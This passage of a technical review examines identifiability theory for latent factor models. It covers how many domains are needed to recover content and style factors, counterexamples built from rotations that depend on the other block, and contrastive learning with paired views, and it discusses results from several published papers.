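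Suppose the factors form a round cloud in each of three domains, with centres at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating everything by 45 degrees moves the centres to (0, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), but every cloud is still round. The rotated factors are therefore independent in every domain, and a model that uses them fits the data as well as the true model does. Adding any number of domains would not help if each one only added another round cloud of the same size.

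Domain 3 in the table does exclude this rotation, because z₁ has variance 1/2 and z₂ has variance 1, which makes the cloud an ellipse. Rotating it by 45 degrees tilts the ellipse and gives the new factors a correlation of about 0.33 in absolute value, so they are no longer independent. But if the two factors had equal variances in every domain, the clouds would change size across domains and remain round, so no domain would exclude the rotation even though the variances change.

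Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner give a more general rule for exponential families, a broad class of distributions that includes the normal distribution. If only one parameter of each factor's distribution changes, the equations can have at most n independent directions, half of the 2n that the proof needs. If two or more parameters change, such as the mean and the variance, they can have all 2n. They also remark that normal factors with changing means and variances are too simple for the theorem. This seems to be a mistake, since such factors meet the paper's condition, as the table shows.

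### The identifiable variational autoencoder

An ordinary variational autoencoder assumes that the factors have the same distribution for every data point, usually a standard normal, so the rotation argument applies to it. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, avoid this by letting the distribution depend on an auxiliary variable u. In their identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE), a small network or a lookup table converts u into the parameters of each factor's distribution. If the factors are normal, each domain has its own mean and variance for every factor. Training is otherwise the same as for an ordinary variational autoencoder.

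This has some advantages over the contrastive methods. The trained model can generate new data, and the theory allows for noise and for fewer factors than observed numbers. But training can recover the factors only if the encoder is flexible enough to represent their true distribution given an image.

Given nk + 1 sufficiently different domains, where k is the number of parameters that change for each factor, the theorem shows that the data determine certain functions of the factors up to a linear map. For a normally distributed factor z whose mean and variance change, these functions are z and z², so k is 2 and the theorem again uses 2n + 1 domains. If k is at least 2, further smoothness conditions remove the linear map and give component-wise recovery.

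When k is 1, recovery depends on which parameter changes. If only the variances of normal factors change, the function is z², which falls and then rises. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that component-wise recovery is then possible, so n + 1 domains can be enough. If only the means change, the function is z itself, and they prove that the linear map cannot be reduced to a reordering of the factors. Changing variances alone would not satisfy the assumption of variability, so recovery can be possible even when that assumption fails, and 2n + 1 domains are not always needed.

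Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on artificial time series with five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 points each. The theorem requires only 11 segments for five normal factors with changing means and variances. The iVAE's MCC was above 0.95, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the factors. The iVAE also did slightly better than time-contrastive learning on this kind of data.

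The difference was larger in a test where one observed number was enough to identify the segment. The time-contrastive network classified the data accurately without recovering the factors. The iVAE, which has to model the whole distribution of the data, still recovered them. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that the theorem also covered discrete observations, but they later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim.

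### Counting only the factors that change

So far, every factor's distribution has changed between domains. In the content-style model only the style factors change, so fewer domains are needed. *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses the same proof, but in step 4 a content factor has the same log density in every domain. Its differences from the reference domain are therefore zero, and its A and B drop out of the equations. If n_s factors change, 2n_s unknowns remain, and 2n_s + 1 domains can determine them. With two style factors and two content factors, this means five domains instead of nine.

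The solution shows that each true style factor depends on exactly one learned number. This must be a learned style number, because the learned content has the same distribution in every domain, and no function of it could have a distribution that changes, as a style factor's does. The style factors are therefore identifiable component-wise. The equations don't separate the content factors from one another, because the unknowns for content have dropped out. Kong and colleagues recover content only as a block, under a different condition.

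Kong and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with two content factors and two style factors. The content had the same standard normal distribution in every domain. The style was also normal, but they drew its means (between −4 and 4) and variances (between 0.01 and 1) at random for each domain. A two-layer network mixed the four factors. To recover them, they trained a variational autoencoder with a separate adjustable transformation of the style for each domain. The table gives averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations for the style score.

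| Domains | MCC for style | R² for content |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 ± 0.12 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.80 ± 0.15 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.90 ± 0.12 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.91 ± 0.09 | 0.85 |

Recovery improved as expected with more domains, but without a sudden jump at five, the smallest number for which the guarantee can apply. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. Five randomly chosen domains may also only barely satisfy its condition, so that small errors in the fit have a large effect. With three seeds and standard deviations this large, the differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain.

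The setup as the paper describes it also has a problem, because the formula for the style distribution gives both style factors the same variance within each domain. If the data followed this formula, every cloud of style values would be round, and no number of domains would rule out a rotation of the style factors. The formula may be shorthand for separate variances, but we cannot tell from the scores alone. Rotating two uncorrelated factors of equal variance by a random angle gives an MCC of 0.90 on average, which is close to the scores for seven and nine domains. A plot of one run with nine domains is more reassuring, since Kong and colleagues report that each learned style number there follows one true style factor.

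### What the number of domains costs in practice

Each additional changing factor requires two more domains, so recovering one factor takes three domains, ten take 21 and thirty take 61. By contrast, *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) finds that two sufficiently different domains can be enough to recover a causal graph. Assumptions about which factors affect which observations can reduce the number of domains needed to recover latent factors.

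Time series can easily provide many domains, because a researcher can cut a long recording into as many segments as the theorem requires. But shorter segments contain less data, and some will have nearly the same distribution. Hyvärinen and Morioka found that, for this reason, their classifier became less accurate as the number of segments grew. Image collections are harder to extend. A new domain may require photographs from another hospital, camera or country, and it helps only if it changes the factors in a way that the existing domains do not. If the images from each new hospital are just brighter, the equations will largely repeat one another.

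Kong and colleagues also applied their method to two standard image collections, PACS and Office-Home. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Office-Home contains images of 65 kinds of everyday object, also in four domains. The task was to classify images in one domain using labels from only the other three. They assumed four changing factors, although the theorem needs nine domains for that many and four domains are enough for only one.

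The method still classified images more accurately than the competing methods, averaging 93.5% on PACS and 76.2% on Office-Home, compared with 91.3% and 74.1% for the best of them. Most of its advantage over a plain classifier came from a training term that rewards confident predictions on the unlabelled images. On PACS, this term raised accuracy from 82.1% to 92.0%, and adding the variational autoencoder raised it to 93.5%. On Office-Home, the autoencoder added only 0.4 percentage points. The theorem concerns the factors that the autoencoder learns, so these results give little evidence that the method recovered the true style factors.

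## Separating content from style as blocks in unpaired domains

Translation between domains requires recovering content and style only as blocks, which takes fewer domains than recovering each factor individually. Von Kügelgen and colleagues relate this aim to independent subspace analysis, a variant of ICA that looks for mutually independent groups of variables.

According to theorems published since 2022, both blocks can be identified from unpaired data, in one case from only two domains. The result for style holds if there are enough domains of the right kind. The results for content assume domain variability, but this assumption fails whenever content is continuous and independent of style. When it fails and there are two or more content factors, style can leak into the learned content without changing the distribution of images in any domain.

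### Recovering style from density ratios

*Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2023) proves that n_s + 1 sufficiently different domains are enough to recover n_s style factors as a block. Recovering each factor separately takes 2n_s + 1 domains. For ten style factors, recovering the block therefore takes 11 domains instead of 21.

The proof is easiest to follow using the ratio of an image's densities in two domains. Suppose a true model with factors (c, s) and a learned model with factors (ĉ, ŝ) both reproduce the data exactly, and content is independent of style in both models.

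1. In the true model, the density of an image in domain k is p(c) times pₖ(s), times a term for how much g stretches space. Only pₖ(s) depends on the domain. Dividing by the density of the same image in a reference domain 0 cancels everything else, so the logarithm of the ratio is rₖ(s) = log pₖ(s) − log p₀(s).
2. The learned model gives the same images the same densities, so its ratio must agree: rₖ(s) = r̂ₖ(ŝ).
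3. Now change one learned content number, ĉⱼ, and hold all the other learned numbers fixed. The right side stays constant, so the left side must too:
 Σᵢ (∂rₖ/∂sᵢ)·(∂sᵢ/∂ĉⱼ) = 0.
4. This equation has n_s unknowns, the derivatives of the true style factors with respect to ĉⱼ. Each domain apart from the reference supplies one equation. If n_s such domains have linearly independent gradients of rₖ, every unknown is zero.

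The true style therefore doesn't change with the learned content, so it depends only on the learned style. Li and colleagues do the same calculation in a different order. They assume that all factors are independent within each domain, but the steps above use only block independence.

The three round clouds from the previous section illustrate the difference between block recovery and component-wise recovery. Their centres are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every style factor has variance 1. The log ratios are s₁ − ½ and s₂ − ½, and their gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are linearly independent. Three domains are therefore enough to recover the style block. A rotation can still mix s₁ and s₂ with each other, but not with content.

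Having n_s + 1 domains is not enough if the gradients of their log ratios all lie along the same line. This happens, for example, when two style factors follow a normal distribution centred at (0, 0) with equal variance in every direction, and only that variance changes between domains. Each log ratio then depends only on the distance from the centre, so its gradient at any given point lies along the line through that point and the centre. Any number of such domains therefore gives at most one useful equation at each point.

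Li and colleagues also use class labels to obtain more distributions. Four domains and seven object classes give 28 combinations, and the factors can have a different distribution in each. They sort the factors by whether the domain, the class, both or neither affects them, and prove that the factors affected by both can be recovered as a block. Labels can't fully replace domains, because a factor that only the domain affects has the same distribution in all seven classes. Its log density therefore has at most four different gradients, so four domains still allow at most three such factors.

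The theorem does not guarantee that the learned content is free of style. For example, its conclusion would allow the learned content to be c + s and the learned style to be s, since the true style is a function of the learned style. Independence rules out this pair because c + s is correlated with s. Papers in this area add a separate assumption to exclude every case where style leaks into the learned content.

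### Domain variability

Kong and colleagues introduced the assumption in the following form. Let A be any set of combinations of content and style that has positive probability in every domain and cannot be written as B × S, where B is a set of content values and S is the set of all style values. Then A must have different probabilities in some pair of domains, and this pair may depend on A.

A set of the form B × S, such as the set of all 3s, restricts content but not style. By the definition of content, it has the same probability in every domain. The assumption requires the probability of every set not of this form to differ between at least two domains.

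An example where the assumption fails shows why this would help. The set containing the white 3s on orange and the green 7s on black has a probability equal to the share of 3s in the orange domain and the share of 7s in the black domain. If both digits are equally common, these probabilities are equal and the assumption fails. An encoder could then give white 3s the same learned content as green 7s, and white 7s the same as green 3s, without changing the distribution of learned content in either domain. Kong and colleagues warn of a similar confusion between the 1s in one domain and the 9s in another.

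If the assumption held, it would give content as a block by the following argument, which Shrestha and Fu also use.

1. Choose a small region of learned content values, and let A be the set of true factors that the encoder sends there. Since the learned content has the same distribution in every domain, A has the same probability in every domain.
2. Split A into two parts. One part contains the content values that land in the region whatever the style. It has the form B × S, so its probability is the same in every domain. The remainder, F, contains the combinations that land in the region only for some styles.
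3. By subtraction, F also has the same probability in every domain. Domain variability forbids this if F has positive probability, so F must be empty.
4. Whether an image's learned content falls in the region therefore depends only on its true content. Since this holds for arbitrarily small regions, the learned content is a function of the true content alone. The encoder is invertible, so this function is invertible too.

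Kong and colleagues prove their content theorem this way, also assuming that the densities are smooth and positive and that all factors are independent within each domain. They give no minimum number of domains for this theorem, but argue that a set with the same probability in every domain is very unlikely to exist when there are many sufficiently different domains.

In 2023, Xie and colleagues proved a theorem for image generation that, as Shrestha and Fu restate it, has the same assumptions and conclusions. It identifies the style factors component-wise and content as a block, and it requires at least 2n_s + 1 domains. Shrestha and Fu object that many translation tasks have only two domains and that it is hard to justify assuming every factor is independent.

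Shrestha and Fu's theorem relies on block independence instead. The encoder must produce content with the same distribution in every domain, and style that is independent of this content. They conclude that, given domain variability, both blocks can be recovered from as few as two domains. They argue that the learned style is statistically independent of the learned content, and therefore of the true content, and infer that it cannot depend on the true content.

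| Theorem | Independence within a domain | Domains | Stated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues; Xie and colleagues | every factor | 2n_s + 1 | style component-wise, content as a block |
| Li and colleagues | every factor | n_s + 1 | style as a block |
| Shrestha and Fu | content from style | 2 | both as blocks |

All the content results in the table assume domain variability. Li and colleagues also use Kong and colleagues' content theorem, but their style result doesn't need it.

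### When the number of factors is unknown

These theorems assume that the numbers of content and style factors are known, which they rarely are in practice. A natural remedy is to give the model more latent dimensions than it could need, but the model can then fail in a new way.

Suppose there are three content factors and two style factors, and the model has ten numbers for each block. The encoder can set all ten content numbers to zero and store all five factors in the style block. A constant has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of everything, so this solution satisfies both of Shrestha and Fu's constraints. But it is useless for translation, because combining the source image's constant content with the target image's style would reproduce the target image. This couldn't happen with exactly two style numbers, because a smooth, invertible encoder can't fit five factors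 into two numbers.

Shrestha and Fu therefore look for the solution with the fewest non-zero style numbers on average. In the example, a clean separation needs two and the constant-content solution needs five, so the penalty favours the clean separation. Their theorem extends the two-domain result to this setting if each block of the model is at least as large as the true one and the density of the factors is positive and finite everywhere.

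The proof compares the learned solution with the true factors padded with zeros. If the learned content failed to distinguish two true content values, the style block would have to distinguish them, and in some region of positive probability it would need more than n_s non-zero numbers, while the true factors need only n_s. An earlier method by Xie and colleagues used a mask to choose how many numbers belong to each block. According to Shrestha and Fu, that method still required the total number of factors and had no supporting theorem.

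Penalising the count of non-zero style numbers is impractical during training because the count changes in jumps, so Shrestha and Fu penalise the sum of the absolute values instead. This substitute is standard but not equivalent, because a network can lower the sum without changing the count by shrinking all its style numbers and enlarging them again in the next layer.

### Sets with equal probability in every domain

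No collection of domains can satisfy domain variability, because it applies to every set that depends on style. Suppose that slant is a content factor, and let the set A contain both images of digits with below-median slant on a bright background and images of digits with above-median slant on a dark background.

If 80% of the backgrounds in one domain are bright, A has probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If 30% are bright in another domain, the probability is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. The share of bright backgrounds always cancels, so A has the same probability in every domain. Since A depends on style, it violates the assumption, and adding more domains cannot change this.

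The example requires only that content be independent of style and that some set of content values have probability exactly one half. Such a set always exists when content is continuous. The theorems of Kong and colleagues and of Shrestha and Fu assume this independence, and their proofs treat content as continuous. Their assumptions therefore contradict one another, and the content theorems as stated apply to no continuous case. Kong and colleagues' remark that such sets are unlikely with many domains is also mistaken, because the sets always exist.

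Later work has kept the assumption. Timilsina and colleagues called it standard in 2026 and took their content result from Shrestha and Fu's proof. They let content and style depend on each other, but this doesn't avoid the problem. A theorem that Lyapunov proved in 1940 implies that, for any finite number of continuous distributions, some set has probability exactly one half under all of them, and one can choose such a set so that it depends on style.

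The assumption is too strong, but the proof needs it only for sets that a smooth, invertible encoder maps to a small region of learned content. Restricting the assumption to these sets may exclude a patchwork of slants and backgrounds. With two or more content factors, however, smooth encoders still produce sets with equal probability in every domain.

### Rotating content by an angle that depends on style

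Let the content be two independent standard normal factors, such as slant and stroke thickness, measured in standard deviations from their averages. Let R(θ) be the rotation of the plane by the angle θ, and let the angle vary smoothly with the style. Define the learned factors as

ĉ = R(θ(s))·c and ŝ = s.

Rotating a pair of independent standard normal variables gives another such pair, so the distribution of ĉ given s is the same for every style s. This means ĉ is independent of the style and has the same distribution in every domain. Its two components are also independent of each other. In domain n, the joint density of the learned factors is φ(ĉ)·pₙ(ŝ), where φ is the two-dimensional standard normal density. The joint density of the true factors has the same form.

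The map is also smooth and invertible, since c = R(−θ(ŝ))·ĉ. A learned model can use the mixing function

ĝ(ĉ, ŝ) = g(R(−θ(ŝ))·ĉ, ŝ)

and reproduce the distribution of images in every domain. But for a fixed c other than zero, ĉ changes whenever the angle does. Style has leaked into the learned content.

This model meets all the requirements that Kong and colleagues and Shrestha and Fu place on a learned model. It has the right number of factors in each block, and the sparsity penalty cannot rule it out because the learned style equals the true style. Domain variability is the only assumption of their theorems that fails here. For example, the first learned content number is positive on a half-plane of content values that turns as the style changes. The resulting set of true factors has probability one half in every domain, however many there are.

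The leak would make translation change the content. Suppose the rotation angle is 0 degrees for the source style and 90 degrees for the target style. A digit with slant 1 and thickness 0 has true content (1, 0) and, in the source style, learned content (1, 0). The generator combines this learned content with the target style and undoes a rotation by 90 degrees, which gives true content (0, −1). A slanted digit of average thickness becomes a thin digit of average slant. The result looks like a normal digit in the right colours, so a discriminator would not detect the error.

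The factors don't have to be normally distributed. For independent factors with other smooth densities, the impossibility theorem's method of converting to normal values and back gives a map of the same kind. More generally, with two or more content factors, a map can move the content values around without changing their density anywhere, and how far it moves them can depend on the style. More domains don't help, because the map preserves the content distribution at each style value.

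The artificial data in the experiment by Kong and colleagues had two standard normal content factors, so they did not determine the content block for any number of domains. Yet the R² for content rose with the number of domains, to 0.85. Training probably favours simple functions, and an encoder that rotates content differently for each style is more complicated than one that doesn't. Better recovery of the style may also have helped.

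However, the score doesn't rule out a moderate leak. The R² would also be 0.85 if the rotation angle varied normally across images with a standard deviation of 23 degrees and everything else were perfect. The same ambiguity applies to the test Li and colleagues ran of their own method on simulated data with eight domains, because they too drew two content factors from a normal distribution with independent components.

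### Rotating style by an angle that depends on content

One can also exchange the roles of content and style. Let the two style factors form a round normal cloud centred at zero, with variance σₙ² in domain n, and let the angle depend on content:

ĉ = c and ŝ = R(θ(c))·s.

For any fixed content, rotating the styles leaves their distribution unchanged, so ŝ is statistically independent of c in every domain, and its variance is still σₙ². The map has the inverse s = R(−θ(ĉ))·ŝ, so a learned model can again reproduce all the data exactly. This time the learned content is perfect, but the learned style is a function of both the true style and the true content.

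The example contradicts a step in Shrestha and Fu's proof. They show that learned style and true content are statistically independent, then infer that the encoder's style output does not depend on content. This doesn't follow, because in the example the output ŝ is independent of c as a random variable but changes with c for a fixed non-zero s. The problem would remain even if another argument had already established that the learned content was correct.

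Translation then produces the right digit in the wrong colours. If the rotation angle is 90 degrees for the target image's content and 0 degrees for the source's, the target style (2, 0) becomes the learned style (0, 2). With no rotation to undo for the source content, the generator renders the source digit in the true style (0, 2) instead of (2, 0).

This can happen here because the density ratios depend only on the distance from zero, so their gradients all lie along the same line and Li and colleagues' condition fails. Adding domains of other sizes doesn't help, but domains with different centres do. A single domain centred at (1, 0) rules out the rotation, because the centre of the rotated cloud would move with the content, making style and content dependent.

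Two domains are generally too few to separate content from style when there are three or more style factors. They give only one ratio of style densities, and this ratio is constant on surfaces within the space of style values. A map can move style values along these surfaces by an amount that depends on content, while preserving both domains' distributions. Such maps exist for any two smooth, positive style densities, so Shrestha and Fu's claim of recovery from two domains cannot hold in general.

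### Which guarantees remain

The style result of Li and colleagues holds under both rotations. Rotating the content does not change the style, and the style can be rotated only if the density ratios have too few independent gradients. If the content and style blocks are independent and n_s + 1 domains satisfy the gradient condition, the data therefore determine the style block, even if the content block remains ambiguous.

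If the learned style is an invertible function of the true style, then among images with the same style, the learned content must be an invertible function of the true content. Two digits in identical colours therefore have the same learned content only if they have the same true content. But this function may differ between styles, so the result does not guarantee that learned content can be compared across styles, which translation requires.

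If there is only one content factor, the data determine it as well. For each fixed style, the learned content is an increasing or a decreasing function of the true content. Because learned content and style are independent, this function must produce the same distribution for every style. Only one increasing function, the one that matches percentile ranks, turns a given distribution into another, and only one decreasing function does. The function can't switch between increasing and decreasing as the style changes smoothly, because it would have to become flat in between. It is therefore the same for every style, so the learned content depends only on the true content.

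Two domains can thus be enough to recover one content factor and one style factor, as Shrestha and Fu's theorem states. For example, the style could be normally distributed with variance 1 in both domains, with mean 0 in one and mean 1 in the other. With more content factors, recovering content as a block requires more information. Pairs of images that share content rule out the content rotation, and Timilsina and colleagues' orthogonality condition on the mixing function rules out both rotations.

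### Experiments on faces

Shrestha and Fu tested their method on AFHQ, the collection of cat, dog and wild animal faces described earlier, and on two collections of human faces. Their generator receives random numbers from two separate sources. One network turns numbers from the first source into content, and a separate network for each domain turns numbers from the second into style, so content and style are independent by construction. Each domain also has its own discriminator.

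The model used 384 numbers to represent content and 128 to represent style, with the sparsity penalty on the style. Shrestha and Fu compared it mainly with the method of Xie and colleagues. They measured image quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images (lower is better), and style diversity by the average perceptual distance between images with the same learned content and different learned styles.

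| Dataset | Domains | FID, Xie and colleagues | FID, Shrestha and Fu | Diversity, Xie and colleagues | Diversity, Shrestha and Fu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFHQ | 3 | 6.28 | 6.19 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| CelebA-HQ | 2 | 5.91 | 5.70 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| CelebA | 7 | 5.18 | 5.27 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

The new method produced images of about the same quality as the earlier method, but with three to five times as much measured variety. In the sample images, the earlier method kept generating the same type of cat for a given pose, while the new one generated many types.

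In the same experiment without the penalty, changing the learned content hardly changed the cat's pose, as one would expect if the model stored nearly everything in the style block. With the penalty, both the pose and the type of cat varied. This is good evidence that the constant-content failure occurs in practice and that the penalty reduces it.

The diversity scores are much weaker evidence that the blocks are clean. If style leaked into the learned content, images with the same learned content could differ in pose as well as breed, which would raise the score. The remaining theory doesn't cover these experiments either, because three domains can satisfy the gradient condition for at most two style factors, and the appearance of cats, dogs and wild animals surely varies in more than two ways.

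The translation results were mixed. Shrestha and Fu's method had a better FID than Xie and colleagues' translation system on animals (13.74 against 19.57), but a slightly worse one on the human faces of CelebA-HQ (16.61 against 15.26). It needed no separate translation network. To translate an image, it searched for the content and style with which the generator best reproduced the image, then replaced the style. Training took about 27 hours in total, compared with 97 for the earlier system.

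Timilsina and colleagues, who were proposing a competing method, later found a much smaller difference in diversity. Shrestha and Fu's method scored 0.40 on AFHQ, compared with 0.34 for Xie and colleagues' method, but 0.26 compared with 0.28 on CelebA-HQ. The large gap in the original experiment may therefore depend on how the methods were implemented or how diversity was measured.

Timilsina and colleagues also held the learned style fixed and varied the learned content, which should have changed the pose but not the animal. With Shrestha and Fu's method, the images instead showed a lion, a wolf and a leopard. This would happen if the learned style depended on content, as in the rotation of style by a content-dependent angle. Imperfect training could also cause it, as could a real dependence between pose and breed in the photographs, which the model cannot represent because it assumes independent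 sources.

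## What paired examples add

A model of unpaired data only has to reproduce the overall distribution of images in each domain, so neither rotation in the previous section affects its fit. Pairs of images known to share content constrain the model more. Such pairs are hard to obtain for translation, as Shrestha and Fu point out, but a computer can make any number of them by altering an image, such as by cropping it or distorting its colours. This is called augmentation, and each member of a pair is a view. A photograph and its caption also form a pair, as do two medical scans of the same patient.

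### The theorem for augmented images

In the model of von Kügelgen and colleagues, the two views in a pair are x = g(c, s) and x̃ = g(c, s̃), with exactly the same content c. For each pair, the augmentation changes a random subset of the style factors and leaves the rest unchanged. Every style factor must have a positive probability of changing, and its new value must be able to fall anywhere in some small neighbourhood of the old one. The theorem also assumes that g is smooth with a smooth inverse, that the factors have a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere, and that the number of content factors is known.

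The encoder f outputs one number between 0 and 1 for each content factor, and training minimises

E‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² − H(f(x)).

The first term is the average squared distance between the outputs for the two views. The second, H, is the entropy of the outputs, which measures how widely they are spread. Without this term, an encoder that gave every image the same output would minimize the loss. Contrastive learning, a common way to train image encoders, approximates this loss by rewarding similar outputs for two views of one image and dissimilar outputs for views of different images.

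The proof has four steps.

1. The lowest possible loss is zero, and some encoder reaches it. This encoder computes the true content and applies Darmois's ranking construction, which makes the outputs uniform. The two views have the same content, so their outputs agree, and no distribution between 0 and 1 has higher entropy than the uniform one.
2. Every other encoder with the lowest loss must therefore also give the same output for both views, with probability one, and have uniform outputs.
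3. Suppose the output depended on a style factor at some point. Since the encoder is smooth, slightly higher and slightly lower values of that factor would give different outputs, and so would all sufficiently similar settings of the factors. The augmentation has a positive probability of moving the style from one side to the other, so some pairs would disagree, which contradicts step 2.
4. The output therefore depends only on content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude from its uniform distribution that it is an invertible function of content.

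Step 3 rules out rotating the content by an angle that depends on style. If two views shared content but differed in style, their content would be rotated by different angles, so their outputs would disagree.

The proof does not assume that content and style are independent, so content may influence style. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' artificial images, for example, the kind of object affects its colour, and hares tend to match their surroundings. The researchers interpret the second view as the same scene with its style changed by an intervention. Changing an effect does not change its cause, so content can stay fixed even if it influences style. If style influenced content, changing the style would normally change the content too. However, because the density is positive, content cannot completely determine style.

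Step 4 has a gap when there are two or more content factors. Suppose the content consists of two independent factors, u₁ and u₂, each uniform between 0 and 1. An encoder can first map them to the point in the unit disc at distance √u₁ from the centre and at an angle of u₂ × 720 degrees. These points are spread evenly over the disc, and the ranking construction then turns them into a uniform distribution on a square. This encoder has the lowest possible loss, but it gives (0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.6) the same output because their angles, 72 and 432 degrees, differ by a full turn.

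The loss therefore guarantees that the output contains no style and that sufficiently similar but distinct contents get different outputs. It doesn't guarantee this for all distinct contents. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove a version for invertible encoders that output both the content and style blocks, where only the content numbers have to agree across the pair. The example doesn't affect that version if the outputs fill the whole latent space. A network also seems unlikely to learn the function in the example, and there is no sign of it in the simulations.

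### Simulations and rendered images

The simulations used five content factors and five style factors, mixed by a three-layer network. The researchers trained encoders with a contrastive loss, then used a nonlinear regression to predict the true factors from the five numbers each encoder produced.

| Probability that a style factor changes | Dependence between factors | R² for content | R² for style |
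|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | none | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | within each block | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | within each block, and of style on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The encoders recovered content in every setting. The 0.80 for style does not by itself show that style leaked into the representation, because style depended on content in that setting and much of it could be predicted from content alone. The 0.37 is harder to explain this way. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute it to correlations among the content factors, which let the encoder store content in effectively fewer than five numbers and use the spare capacity for style. The theorem rules this out for an encoder with the lowest possible loss, so these encoders had not reached that minimum.

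Using the rendered images of seven kinds of object described earlier, the researchers compared ordinary augmentations with direct changes to the factors. To change a factor directly, they rendered the scene again with, for example, different hues. The table gives the accuracy for the kind of object and R² for the other two factors.

| How the views differ | Kind of object | Spotlight position | Background hue |
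|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted colours | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Hues changed directly | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Rotated image | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Object's rotation changed directly | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Distorting the colours of an image shouldn't affect what object it shows, yet the encoder lost most of the information about the kind of object. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest this is likely because the distortion produces images that the original factors could not have produced. These images may have new features that stay the same within a pair, which the encoder can use instead of the kind of object. Rotating the whole image also moves the object, so it changes more than the rotation factors.

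Even for the direct changes, the results did not fully match the theorem. When only the hues changed, the object's position and rotation were content, but R² was 0.15 for one of the three position coordinates and about 0.30 for the rotation angles. Each kind of object had its own typical rotation, and given how the researchers sampled the angles, knowing only the kind of object would give an R² of about 0.28. The encoder's output therefore contained almost no information about rotation beyond what the kind of object provides. An earlier layer of the same network, with 100 outputs, had an R² of 0.88 for that position coordinate and about 0.7 for the angles, so the network had extracted much of this content and then discarded it.

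### Recovering style as well

Making representations agree across pairs recovers only the factors that the views share. Lyu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision*, also try to recover each view's private factors, which play the role of style. In their model, each view has its own mixing function, and the shared factors and the two sets of private factors are all independent of one another. This independence assumption is stronger than the one in the theorem above.

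Lyu and colleagues require invertible encoders and train them to maximise the correlation between the shared parts of the two outputs. Their theorem for the private factors also requires the private part of each output to be independent of the shared part. They conclude that this recovers the private factors as a block. But the rotation of style by a content-dependent angle meets all these conditions, so the conclusion fails when a view has two or more private factors. Pairing doesn't help, because the other view contains no information about these factors. The conclusion does hold for a single private factor, by the same percentile-rank argument as for a single content factor in unpaired data.

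Several domains can supply the missing information if they satisfy the density-ratio condition of Li and colleagues.

Another option is to use what is known about each augmentation. In *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*, Eastwood, von Kügelgen and Ericsson (2023) add several style outputs, each trained to stay the same under all augmentations but one. With cropping and colour distortion, for instance, one output must stay the same under cropping but may change under colour distortion. Training also maximises the joint entropy of the outputs, which discourages redundancy among them. Eastwood et al. prove that this method identifies content and individual style factors.

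### Images and their captions

Images and captions are different kinds of data, so a single mixing function cannot produce both. In *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) give each kind of data its own mixing function, its own encoder and some factors that the other kind lacks, such as camera noise or phrasing. Their theorem is again that optimizing for agreement and entropy recovers the shared content as a block, and their claim of invertibility has the same gap. In their simulations, R² was at least 0.95 for content and 0.00 for the factors specific to one kind of data.

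Another experiment used rendered images paired with short generated captions. Image and caption always agreed on the object's shape and rough position, but only loosely on its colour, because the caption used the nearest colour name from one of three randomly chosen palettes. The encoders recovered shape and position well once they had three or four outputs, and with more they also encoded some of the colour. They mostly discarded the object's rotation and the background colour, which the captions never mentioned.

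The text encoder, however, kept enough information to identify which of five types of phrase was used with 48–80% accuracy, even though the images contained no information about the phrasing. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to the phrasing being discrete, while the theorem assumes continuous factors.

Real captions omit details and contain errors. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, model both problems. In their example, a picture of a large black cat has a caption that describes a red cat and doesn't mention its size. If captions always omit size and sometimes get the colour wrong, the theorem implies that the learned representation depends only on shape, even though size and colour are visible in the image.

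Cai and colleagues claim only that the representation is locally invertible around almost every value of the unaffected factors, which is compatible with the double turn around the disc. They also note that the contrastive loss used in practice may have different minimisers from the loss in the theorem. They argue that losing the affected factors harms tasks that need them, but can help when those factors vary unpredictably between the training data and later use.

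### Views that overlap in part

Two views give one block of shared factors, but more views can divide the factors more finely. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, compare this to a patient who has an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test, each of which shows only part of the patient's condition. Their main example has six factors and four views:

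| View | Factors it depends on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

Requiring agreement between views 1 and 2 recovers factors 1, 2, 3 and 5 as a block. Adding view 3 narrows the block to 1, 2 and 3, and adding view 4 leaves only 1 and 2. This works even if the factors depend on one another. No choice of views can separate factor 1 from factor 2, because every view contains both.

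Yao and colleagues also give a rule for subtracting one block from another when the removed factors are independent of the remaining ones. Removing factors 1 and 2 from the block of 1, 2 and 3 isolates factor 3, and other sets of three views isolate factors 4, 5 and 6 in the same way. The rule relies on the same reasoning as Lyu and colleagues' result for private factors, so it is safe here because only one factor remains, but it can fail when two or more remain.

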